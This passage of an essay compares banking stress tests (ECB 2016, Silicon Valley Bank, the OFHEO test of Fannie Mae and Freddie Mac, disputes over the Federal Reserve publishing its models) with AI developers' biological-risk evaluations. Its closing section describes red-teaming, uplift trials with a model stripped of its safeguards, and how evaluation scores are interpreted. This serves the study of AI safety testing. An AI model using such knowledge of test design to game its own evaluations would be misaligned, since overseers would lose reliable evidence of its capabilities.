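The 2016 evidence suggests that a stress test can discipline banks even when they game it. Banks gamed the test by changing their projections, but supervisors' questions still seem to have led them to change what they lent and bought. Optimistic projections may even have helped prompt those questions, since a bank could be flagged if its projection was well below the ECB's own estimate. But this requires supervisors to have an independent estimate and to look closely at banks that seem strong as well as those that seem weak.

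The average tested bank reduced its risk per euro of exposure by about a tenth relative to untested banks. The model changes hid losses worth 1.7% of capital at the average bank and 15% at the ten banks that benefited most. By a rough comparison, if each bank had reduced its capital by the full amount hidden, the average bank would still have had more capital per unit of risk. The ten banks would have had less, assuming they cut risk as much as the average bank did. Banks probably gained less than this from gaming, because the ECB, unlike the Federal Reserve, did not set extra capital requirements by formula.

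Kok and colleagues suggest on VoxEU that supervisors could produce the projections themselves and still question banks during and after the test. Niepmann and Stebunovs also think supervisor-run models leave less room for manipulation. But in 2016 supervisors questioned banks because the banks had to defend their own projections. If supervisors produced the projections, they would need another reason to question banks, such as a review of banks' planning like the one that was once part of the annual US test.

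## Silicon Valley Bank, which failed outside the test

Dexia and Banco Popular both failed within a year of coming through a European stress test. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups that collapsed in March 2023, never took the Federal Reserve's test, though many people believe it passed. It is not among the 23 banks listed in the Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023), or on the previous year's list.

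SVB's failure exposed two gaps in the stress test rather than a wrong result. The test did not yet include the bank, and its scenarios did not include the rise in interest rates that ruined it. Including the bank without changing the scenarios would probably not have been enough.

### Why SVB was not yet in the test

In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve traced the delay in testing SVB. Under the rules that followed the financial crisis, banks with average assets of $50 billion or more took the test every year. SVB reached that size around the start of 2018, so after a transition period it would have taken its first test in 2020.

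In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to do about banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve decided to test banks like SVB in that range, but only in even-numbered years. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021. Under the rules, a bank that passed $100 billion by 30 September became subject to the test in January of the second calendar year afterwards, which for SVB was January 2023. Since 2023 was an odd-numbered year, SVB's first test would have been in 2024.

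| | Older rules | Rules after 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset threshold | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| SVB's first supervisory test | 2020 | 2024 |
| Frequency for a bank like SVB | Every year | Every two years |
| Stress tests run by the bank itself on its capital | Twice a year | Not required |

SVB would have faced tests in 2020, 2021 and 2022 under the older rules. By the end of 2021 it had more than $200 billion of assets, four times the old threshold for testing. A long transition period before testing is most dangerous for a firm that changes quickly, and AI developers change faster than banks.

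Signature Bank and First Republic, two other large American banks, also failed that spring. The enhanced rules did not cover either bank because they applied to bank holding companies and neither bank had one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*.

### How the bank failed

In 2020 and 2021 investors put large sums into start-ups, which deposited much of the money at SVB. The bank used these deposits to buy government bonds and mortgage bonds backed by government agencies. The bonds had little risk of default, but many would not mature for ten years or more, while customers could withdraw their deposits at any time.

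When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more. A standard approximation is:

**Percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield in percentage points**

Duration, measured in years, describes how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review, puts it at 6.2 years for the bonds that SVB intended to hold to maturity. Those bonds made up about $91 billion of its assets at the end of 2022. Ten-year Treasury yields rose by roughly 2.3 percentage points that year. Multiplying that rise by the duration gives an estimated loss of 14%, or $13 billion. The unrealised loss on these bonds grew by $13.9 billion during 2022, to $15.2 billion, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general.

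Accounting rules let SVB leave this loss off its balance sheet because it planned to keep the bonds until they matured. Including the loss would have used up nearly all of its $15.5 billion of equity. SVB also had $2.5 billion of losses on bonds it classed as available for sale, and it had opted to leave such losses out of its regulatory capital. The table shows how much these choices mattered. Its last figure is a rough calculation that leaves out tax relief, which would improve it.

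| Unrealised losses counted, end of 2022 | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|
| None, as reported | 12.1% |
| Bonds available for sale | 10.4% |
| All bonds, before tax relief on those held to maturity | About −3% |

The reported ratio was about two points better than the average for similar banks. SVB had owned hedges that would have gained value as rates rose, but it removed them in 2022 because it expected rates to fall.

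About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with 41% at similar banks, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. They asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning. The deposit insurer later estimated its own loss at $16.1 billion.

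### The interest rates in the scenario

If Congress and the Federal Reserve had kept the older rules and SVB had taken the 2022 test, the bank would have faced an adverse scenario of deep recession, in which demand and inflation fall and interest rates usually fall too. The table compares the interest rates in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) and in the 2023 scenario with actual rates during 2022. The last row applies the duration formula to bonds like SVB's.

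| | 2022 adverse scenario | 2023 adverse scenario | Actual change in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month Treasury rate | Stays at 0.1% | 4.0% to 0.1% | 0.1% to 4.0% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | About 1.5% to 0.75% | Falls by nearly 3.25 points | About 1.5% to just under 4% |
| Approximate effect on bonds with a duration of 6.2 years | +5% | +20% | −14% |

The bonds that ruined SVB would have gained value in either scenario, though mortgage bonds gain less than the formula implies because homeowners refinance when rates fall. The older rules would have made SVB count gains and losses on its available-for-sale bonds, so falling long-term rates would have added to its capital in the test. Lower short-term rates would have reduced the income from its floating-rate loans, but in the 2022 scenario those rates had almost no room to fall. SVB might not have done well, because the recession would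 still have caused loan losses, but a poor result would not have revealed the danger that rising rates posed to its bonds.

A table in the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* shows that short-term rates did not rise in any adverse scenario from 2019 to 2023. A scenario designed around a recession can also become a worse test for rising rates as the danger from them grows. Because rates had risen so much in 2022, they had further to fall in the 2023 scenario, so bonds like SVB's would have gained even more value.

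The Federal Reserve partly accounted for rising rates in its 2022 test. The baseline scenario, which followed private forecasts, had the three-month rate reaching 1.5% by early 2025. The test also included a sudden rise in Treasury yields, but applied it only to banks with large trading operations. But by mid-June 2022, mortgage rates were about 5.8%, which the American Bankers Association (2022) pointed out was above their highest level in either scenario.

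### Whether a test with rising rates would have caught it

Covas, of the Bank Policy Institute, argues that a test with rising rates might not have made SVB hold more capital, because higher interest income would have offset some of the fall in bond prices. Feldberg suspects some self-interest in this argument but thinks Covas has a point.

The capital figures partly support Covas. SVB's capital ratio was 10.4% after counting losses on its available-for-sale bonds. That was 5.9 percentage points above the 4.5% minimum, so SVB would have fallen short only if its stress capital buffer had been higher than 5.9%. The much larger losses on its other bonds would not have affected the ratio unless SVB had to sell them.

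But the argument about interest income depends on depositors staying and accepting low interest. SVB assumed the same when it expected to profit from rising rates. Instead, its customers withdrew cash to run their businesses, and on 8 March the bank told investors to expect lower income in 2023. A useful rising-rate scenario therefore needed to include departing depositors as well as falling bond prices, since withdrawals force a bank to sell its bonds and turn paper losses into real ones.

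A capital test is a poor guide to a bank's risk from a run, as Dexia's failure had shown in 2011. Dexia lost its funding over weeks, but SVB's customers tried to withdraw 86% of its deposits in two days. Almost no bank keeps enough cash to cover such withdrawals, however much capital it has.

Capital still mattered, because customers ran when they began to doubt that SVB was solvent. The $2.25 billion it tried to raise in March 2023 equaled about two percentage points of its capital ratio. If a test had required it to raise that money in 2021, when its share price was at its peak, it might never have had to make the announcement that started the run. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

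### The tests that did give a warning

Simpler tests had already revealed SVB's weaknesses. One international standard, which American regulators helped write but never adopted, measures how far a sudden change in interest rates would reduce a bank's economic value, including the value of bonds it plans to hold to maturity. A bank is an outlier if the fall exceeds 15% of its Tier 1 capital. In its annual reports, SVB estimated that a two-point rise in rates would reduce its economic value by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. These are percentages of economic value, not Tier 1 capital, so the comparison is inexact, but Feldberg has no doubt that SVB would have breached the standard.

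SVB also ran its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank has enough cash to meet withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter on the bank and its parent company, SVBFG, reports shortfalls of about $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 days in the late summer of 2022. The bank planned to arrange more borrowing, but in October it also changed two assumptions in the 30-day test. One change reduced the cash it needed by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. Similarly, when its measure of economic value broke the bank's own limits in April, it assumed that deposits would stay longer, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing the actual risk.

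SVB responded to a bad result by changing the model, which is plainly gaming. That gives less reason to hope that earlier supervisory tests would have disciplined the bank. It might have tried to game the Federal Reserve's requirements too, although it could not have changed the Federal Reserve's own models.

Supervisors were slow too. They knew about the October changes and planned to assess them in 2023. Their monitoring staff had put SVB's parent on a watch list by June 2022, but the Federal Reserve OIG found that examiners had scheduled a review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023, two months after the bank failed. This supports the evidence defence fairly well, because imperfect tests had found real weaknesses months in advance, but it doesn't support the discipline defence, because nobody made the bank fix them in time. The warnings were also too mild, given that customers tried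 to withdraw $142 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports that some observers conclude ordinary supervision was more likely than the enhanced rules to catch SVB's problems. The Federal Reserve's review gives one reason to doubt that the two can be separated so clearly. The older rules would also have required SVB to design stress scenarios around its own weaknesses, and supervisors would have checked that work.

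### Several scenarios and reverse stress tests

A stress test needs at least two scenarios to cover both rising and falling interest rates. Feldberg and his colleagues had recommended using several scenarios about a decade before SVB failed. Using several would also make the test harder to game. SVB removed its hedges against rising rates to protect its income against falling rates, and a test with only a falling-rate scenario would have favoured that choice.

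The main difficulty is deciding how to turn several results into one requirement. If a bank's ratio falls by 5 points in a recession and 6 points when rates rise, using the worst result gives a buffer of 6% before dividends, and using the average gives 5.5%. Using the worst result protects better against each danger, but adding a scenario can then raise requirements and never lower them, which gives banks a reason to oppose new scenarios.

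The Federal Reserve has adopted extra scenarios only as experiments. In February 2023, a month before SVB failed, it published its first exploratory market shock, which assumed higher inflation than the main scenario. It applied the shock only to the largest American banks and did not use the results to set capital requirements. After the failures it announced a wider set of exploratory scenarios. The 2024 results covered stresses to banks' funding, as JD Supra's *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus* describes, but did not change any bank's requirement either. The 2026 test still used a single recession to measure capital, and the proposals that preceded the 2026 rules refined that approach.

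Regulators also proposed in 2023 that all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023). The rule would have lowered SVB's reported capital ratio but left out its much larger losses on bonds held to maturity.

In a reverse stress test, the tester starts with a failed bank and looks for plausible ways it could have failed, rather than choosing a crisis and calculating the loss. At the end of 2022, a tester could have run two such searches on SVB without predicting interest rates. The first was for the rise in yields that would produce a loss equal to the bank's equity. Each one-point rise cost about $5.6 billion on the bonds held to maturity, so a total rise of a little under three points was enough. The second was for the number of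 large customers who would have to leave before the bank ran out of cash, and it would have led to the small circle of investors and start-ups who supplied most of its deposits.

Reverse tests are less useful for setting capital requirements, because the tester chooses the size of the loss at the start and each bank may reach it through a different scenario. They also depend on honest judgements about what is plausible, and SVB's managers thought their customers were loyal. For 2026 the ECB planned a version in which every bank looks for geopolitical events that would lower its CET1 ratio by three percentage points. An AI developer could similarly start from a particular harm and look for combinations of model, tools and user that could produce it, including ones its usual tests leave out.

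## Publishing the test model

Silicon Valley Bank improved the results of its own tests by changing their assumptions. A bank cannot change the Federal Reserve's models, but if it knows them in detail, it can buy assets whose risks they underestimate. For years the Federal Reserve published only an outline of its models. Banks sued for more disclosure in 2024, and the Federal Reserve now invites public comment on the models and scenarios. Another American regulator had already published in full the test it used for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both companies reported passing that test every quarter until they collapsed.

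### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and either keep them or bundle them into securities whose payments they guarantee. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American home loans. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to use a stress test to set their capital requirement. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test, which came into force in the third quarter of 2002 (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*).

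Every quarter, OFHEO projected the performance of each company's existing mortgages over ten hard years, once with interest rates rising sharply and once with rates falling. The company needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout, plus 30% to cover management and operating failures. At the centre of the test was a statistical model of what happens to a mortgage:

**Probability of default in a quarter = exp(D) ÷ [1 + exp(D) + exp(R)]**

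D is a loan's score for default, and R is its score for early repayment. A loan gets points toward each score for features such as its age, its original size relative to the value of the home, and the chance that the home is now worth less than the debt. OFHEO worked out the points from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never revised them.

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion. OFHEO had made Fannie Mae correct its accounts in 2005, which reduced its 2003 capital to almost exactly the test's requirement.

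The test did not constrain the companies either. Between 2003 and 2007 Freddie Mac's capital requirement under the test stayed below 2% of its assets, while a simpler minimum set by law ranged from 3% to 4.5%. The simpler rule was always stricter, so the stress test never required Freddie Mac to hold more capital. The test also gave false comfort. In 2002 Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting the test's standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

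### What a newer model would have shown

OFHEO had published every equation in its model, so Frame and colleagues could rebuild it for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, so a mild scenario cannot explain its errors. Defaults during the crisis still ran at four to five times the predicted rate. At the end of 2007, the two-year default rate was about 2%, while the model predicted about 0.5%.

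The economists then recalculated the points every quarter, using the latest seven years of data. This alone roughly halved the errors after 2006. The old data implied that a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the newer data implied that it was 16 times as likely. A third version of the model added local unemployment, county house prices, borrowers' credit scores and whether the lender had documented their income.

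The table shows when each version would have required more capital than the legal minimum for guaranteed mortgages, which was 0.45% of the loans. The last column replaces OFHEO's house-price scenario with actual house prices after 2006.

| Version of the model | Passes 0.45% under OFHEO's scenario | Capital needed at the takeover | Passes 0.45% under real house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
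| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% | Almost a year earlier |
| Updated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% | By the end of 2006 |

Updating the model would therefore have given OFHEO a warning three quarters earlier, and a much stronger one by the time of the takeover. The longer warning in the last column depends on hindsight. OFHEO's scenario had house prices falling by 11% from peak to trough, and they actually fell by 18%, a national decline without precedent in the available records. Frame and colleagues do not fault OFHEO for the milder figure, since a regulator that prepared for every conceivable crash would impose costs out of proportion to the benefit. They are more critical of the timing, because prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to go bad.

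Even the best version gave no warning in 2004 or 2005, because the test covered only the loans a company already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. GAO had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

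A warning in late 2007 would also have come while house prices were falling. To meet a sharply higher requirement, the companies would have had to sell a lot of shares, charge more for their guarantees or buy fewer mortgages, and any of these could have made the crash worse.

### Why OFHEO kept the old model

The 1992 law required the test to be specific enough that anyone with the right data could run it. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to be able to predict their requirements and investors needed to be able to check them. OFHEO put the whole model into a formal regulation, so any change to the model had to go through the rulemaking process.

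Frame and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the frozen model. They also describe why the regulator, OFHEO, had good cause to fear the companies it regulated. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in the agency's initial 2005 budget withheld the money until its director was replaced.

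The political explanation seems at least as strong as the legal one. OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so publication had not made change impossible. The same agency might have let a secret model become just as outdated. Publication also enabled outsiders to find the problem, although OFHEO did not act on it in time.

The case is weaker evidence that companies game a published test. Frame and colleagues argue that publishing the full test let the companies take risks the model did not capture and gave them less reason to invest in risk management. For example, the model ignored credit scores and missing paperwork, and both companies bought many poorly documented loans during the boom. But adding those two variables did little to improve the forecasts. Adding local unemployment and county house prices helped much more, and a company can't easily exploit their omission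 by choosing loans that merely look safe.

### From the lawsuit to the 2026 rules

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise its stress test. Later that month the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Fed anyway. Banking Exchange's *Banking Associations Call for Greater Transparency in Fed's Stress Testing Framework* reports that they argued the test violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, because it lacked transparency and public input.

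The banks' legal argument is that the models work like a regulation, because the stress capital buffer makes each bank's test result binding. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging the results, and in October it published its models, its method of designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios for comment. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, supported the change but was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Barr was the only governor to vote against it.

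He was again the only dissenter when the board adopted the final rules in September 2026. The board must now invite comments every year on the coming scenarios and on any material change to the models. 鲍 reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks instead of one, and the shock that causes the larger loss will count. This is the stricter of the two ways to combine scenarios, but it applies only to the trading part of the test.

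The board also approved the models for the 2027 test and immediately proposed further changes to them (Federal Reserve, 2026). So far, public comment has not stopped the models from changing. It is not yet clear whether the Federal Reserve can still make a model stricter quickly. That will depend largely on whether it treats a routine update with new data as a material change, which matters because routine updates alone would have halved OFHEO's errors.

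Two-year averaging starts in 2028, so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment. If a bank's real risk stays the same and each year's result is off by an independent random amount, the average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. The typical yearly swing is then half as large as it would be without averaging, which matches the Federal Reserve's estimate. The typical error in the buffer falls by only about 29%, because averaging two independent errors divides their usual size by the square root of two.

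Averaging also delays the increase in a bank's buffer when the bank really becomes riskier. If its capital ratio falls by 5 points in one test and 8 points in the next, its buffer, leaving out dividends, is 6.5% for the first year instead of 8%. For the bank in the earlier example, with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the required capital is $1.5 billion less than it would be under the latest result alone.

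### A test without consequences in 2026

The Federal Reserve froze banks' buffers until 2027, while the reforms were under way. Bowman's reason was that public comments would let it "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models" before it calculated new buffers (quoted in RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Barr voted against the freeze, calling the existing buffers outdated and describing the freeze as the stagnation he had expected public comment to cause (Barr, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026).

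All the banks stayed above the minimum in the June results. Credit cards accounted for about $200 billion of the projected losses, business loans for $160 billion and commercial property loans for $75 billion. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest fall since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

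Banks' strong recent interest income was only part of the reason. Interest rates also fell less in this scenario than in the previous one, which reduced the gains on banks' bonds but increased their projected interest income (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bonds still gained value because the scenario was again a recession with falling rates, the kind of test that would not have revealed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank.

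Since the ratio fell less than in 2025, new buffers would probably have been no higher on average, and the freeze may have kept some requirements higher than they would otherwise have been. But it meant that a bank that had become riskier during the year faced no increase. Barr also objected that the Federal Reserve had introduced several model changes that made the 2026 test milder and left out others that would have kept it realistic. Some of the improvement in the results may therefore reflect changes in the models rather than in the banks.

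After the results, the large banks' dividends and repurchases passed the record set in 2019. Their capital requirements had not changed, so the test did not directly permit the increase. The banks paid out capital they held above those requirements.

### Why Bowman and the banks wanted publication

In remarks reported by the ABA Banking Journal, Bowman complained that the test has never been open enough, that its results vary too much from year to year, and that banks have no proper way to appeal. The last point is slightly overstated, since Morgan Stanley had persuaded the Federal Reserve to recalculate its buffer only a month earlier. But that case also supports her complaint about openness, because if one bank with a partial view of the models could find assumptions worth changing, many outsiders with a full view should find more.

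Accuracy matters more when the result is binding. In the earlier example, raising the estimated loss by a fifth used up almost all of a bank's spare capital. A firm can reasonably ask to see a calculation that forces it to cut its dividend. "Regulated firms should be subject to clearly articulated and transparent rules," Bowman said in October 2025, as quoted in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025).

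Publication also makes the Federal Reserve accountable to people other than banks. Academics can rerun the models, as Frame and colleagues did with OFHEO's, and critics who think a model is too lenient can now point to the equation. Bowman says the public will be more confident that the test properly reflects the risks banks take. The banks' associations say predictable requirements let banks plan more carefully.

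Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, disagrees. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said of the averaging proposal, according to Banking Dive. She conflates two kinds of uncertainty. A bank should prepare for crises it cannot predict, but that is no reason to make it guess how the Federal Reserve will revise its credit card model, since the revision has nothing to do with the next crisis. Keeping a model secret is useful only if it stops banks from gaming the test or makes them more careful, and the main argument for secrecy is that it does both.

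### Barr's case against publication

Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. He predicts that each bank will compare the published loss rates with its own estimates and move into assets where the Federal Reserve's figure is too low. He also expects more temporary hedges and more window dressing around the date of the balance sheet used in the test. He notes that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

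Secrecy had not prevented gaming, however. Banks bought the macro hedges of the late 2010s without full access to the models. They needed to know only that the scenario would be a deep recession, which was never much of a secret. A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, says that examiners will "closely monitor changes in firms' portfolios" and make sure banks hold enough capital. Monitoring eventually worked against the hedges, but a bank with the full equations could make many small adjustments, each much harder for an examiner to notice than a large hedge.

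His other main argument is that comments will only push requirements down, because banks will object to every assumption that overstates their losses but not to those that understate them. This can make the model worse even if every complaint is correct. In the earlier example, the bank's projected loss of $9 billion might be right only because the model overestimates card losses by $1 billion and underestimates business loan losses by the same amount. If the bank points out the first mistake and the Federal Reserve fixes it, the projection falls to $8 billion, which is too low, and the buffer drops from 5.5% to 4.5%.

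The first round of comments gives this argument some support, because the banks pushed in the direction Barr expected. Six trade associations called the proposed 2026 scenarios "overly severe", according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, whereas Barr thought the main scenario was at the mild end compared with past tests. The Federal Reserve made some changes, but Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) describes the final scenarios as substantially similar to the proposed ones.

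He is more worried about the models. By his account, the new versions of the models for loan losses, trading losses and operational failures such as fraud would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve proposed these changes before it received any comments, so the comments cannot have caused them, although the lawsuit may have influenced the board.

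The Federal Reserve replied that a stricter income model would largely cancel out the difference, and it expects the final rules to have no material effect on total requirements. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the new income model relies on the industry's own estimates of fees and expenses, which banks would have reason to make optimistic. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve asked for further comments on how to model income other than interest.

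Barr also predicts that banks will hold less capital above their requirements once the test becomes routine. The record payouts of 2026 fit that prediction, but high profits could also explain them. Kohn and Liang found that banks with more variable results did not hold more of this extra capital, which also counts against the prediction.

It is hard to answer his point that the board can publish a secret model at any time but, once it has, can restore secrecy only by replacing the model. He wanted the board to ask whether disclosure was a good idea before releasing the details, but it released them along with the request for comments.

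### How much a regulator should reveal

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, a 2023 theoretical paper by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, analyzes the trade-off in revealing the test model. Banks game the test if they know the model. But if it is secret, a bank that cannot tell whether a loan will pass may decide not to make it, even when the loan would be good for society.

In a hypothetical example, a bank is considering a new type of business lending. It will earn $10 million if the loans pass the test and lose $30 million if they fail, because it will then have to raise capital on poor terms. It thinks there is a 40% chance they will fail.

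| What the regulator does | Chance of failing, as the bank sees it | Bank's expected gain | Does the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a strict model secret | 40% | −$6 million | No |
| Keeps an easier model secret | 20% | +$2 million | Yes |
| Reveals that the loans will pass | 0% | +$10 million | Yes |
| Reveals that the loans will fail | 100% | −$30 million | No |

Under the strict secret test, the bank never makes the loans, although they would pass six times out of ten. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, but the easier test passes some loans that the stricter model would have caught. If the regulator reveals the model, the bank lends exactly when the loans will pass. That would be ideal if the model were perfect, but with an imperfect model the bank will look for dangerous loans that still pass.

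Leitner and Williams show that an easier secret test can solve the problem of timid banks, but that some disclosure may still be better, for example when banks are keen to take risks. A secret test may not deter such banks from making bad loans. A bolder bank that expects to earn $25 million from the loans has an expected gain of $3 million under the strict secret test, so it lends without knowing whether the loans will pass. It would not lend if it were told that they would fail.

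The theory supports disclosing some things and hiding others, so it does not settle the American dispute in favour of either Barr or Bowman. The right mix depends on how boldly banks behave and how much damage a capital shortfall does. The theory also takes the regulator's model as given, so it does not address Bowman's best argument, that outsiders will improve the model, or Barr's reply that most of their improvements will favour the banks.

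AI developers usually run their own capability tests, so nobody can keep those tests secret from them. An outside evaluator could publish its methods but keep the individual questions private, which would also help keep the questions out of training data.

### When every bank uses the same model

Publication may also change how banks manage their own risks. Once a bank knows the model that sets its capital requirement, it has less reason to pay for a different one. Barr fears a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Federal Reserve's view of risk and concentrate their holdings in assets for which it requires little capital.

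If 20 banks use separate models that each have a 10% chance of missing some new danger, and the models make their mistakes independently, about two banks will miss it. The other 18 can keep lending or buy the two that fail. If all 20 use the Federal Reserve's model instead, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the danger and a 90% chance that none does. The expected number of mistaken banks is two in both cases, but the shared model makes a collapse of the whole system far more likely. Real banks already learn from similar data, so publication would worsen an existing problem.

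Some of Kohn and Liang's interviewees saw such copying in 2019, before the full models were public. At the time, the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's capital plan if the bank's own analysis was poor, but it gave up that power in 2020.

### Separating the test from the requirement

Barr's proposal to set the buffers by ordinary regulation would avoid most of the dispute. Barr argues that the test would no longer determine a legal requirement, so the law would not oblige the board to publish the models. The board could change them at any time and run several scenarios a year. Most banks would keep a 2.5% buffer. The largest trading banks would need more, probably linked to the risks in their trading, and in exceptional cases the board could order a particular bank to hold extra capital.

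He accepts that requirements would then match each bank's risks less closely. A bigger problem is that a weak result would lead to more capital only if supervisors chose to act on it. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had warnings and acted too slowly. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute calls the plan poor policy and says it would break the Federal Reserve's commitments to the public and to a federal court.

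## Biological-risk tests that led AI developers to add safeguards

Barr's plan would leave supervisors to decide how to respond to a weak stress test result. AI developers already make similar decisions about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out, based on its tests, that the model would help novices obtain biological weapons. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took a similar step two months later. These are the closest AI equivalents to requiring a bank to hold more capital after a stress test, except that nobody outside the two companies ordered the safeguards.

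### How developers test for biological risk

The simplest tests are exam questions. For its 2025 models, Anthropic used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte, and compared the models' answers with those of people with relevant doctorates. Such questions are easy to repeat, but a model that knows the facts may still be of little use to someone carrying out a long project. Developers therefore also give models longer tasks, such as planning a whole sequence of laboratory work.

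In expert probing, usually called red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days asking a model for help with a dangerous project. Unlike in a fixed exam, they can follow up on promising answers, but the result is an opinion rather than a score.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic calculated:

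**Uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it**

The internet-only group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two new models, averaged 63%. The table shows these results as uplift, next to some of the other tests.

| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
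| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 64% | 72% |
| Questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 passed an upper limit only on the first virology task. In the uplift trial, it stayed below even the lower limit of 2.8×, but Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to be reassuring. This caution was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given an uplift of 2.9×. The trial also could not have shown the 5× uplift set as the upper limit, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet-only average. However, Anthropic had an alternative limit based on raw scores.

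The knowledge questions did not distinguish between the two models, and Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. On another set of virology questions, Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the experts' average, so a high score no longer meant much. Deloitte's red-teamers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they found that both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every plan in the uplift trial contained at least one critical failure.

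### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use them. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 reached this threshold. But the policy required stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below it, and Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4.

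In the earlier probability example, a clean result left a 2.4% chance of a dangerous ability with a good test and 13% with a poor one. Suppose this rule requires safeguards unless the chance is below 5%. After a clean result, the developer could release the model without safeguards only if it had used the good test. The rule protects against weak tests and gives the developer a reason to improve them, as long as the developer is honest about how often the tests miss a dangerous ability.

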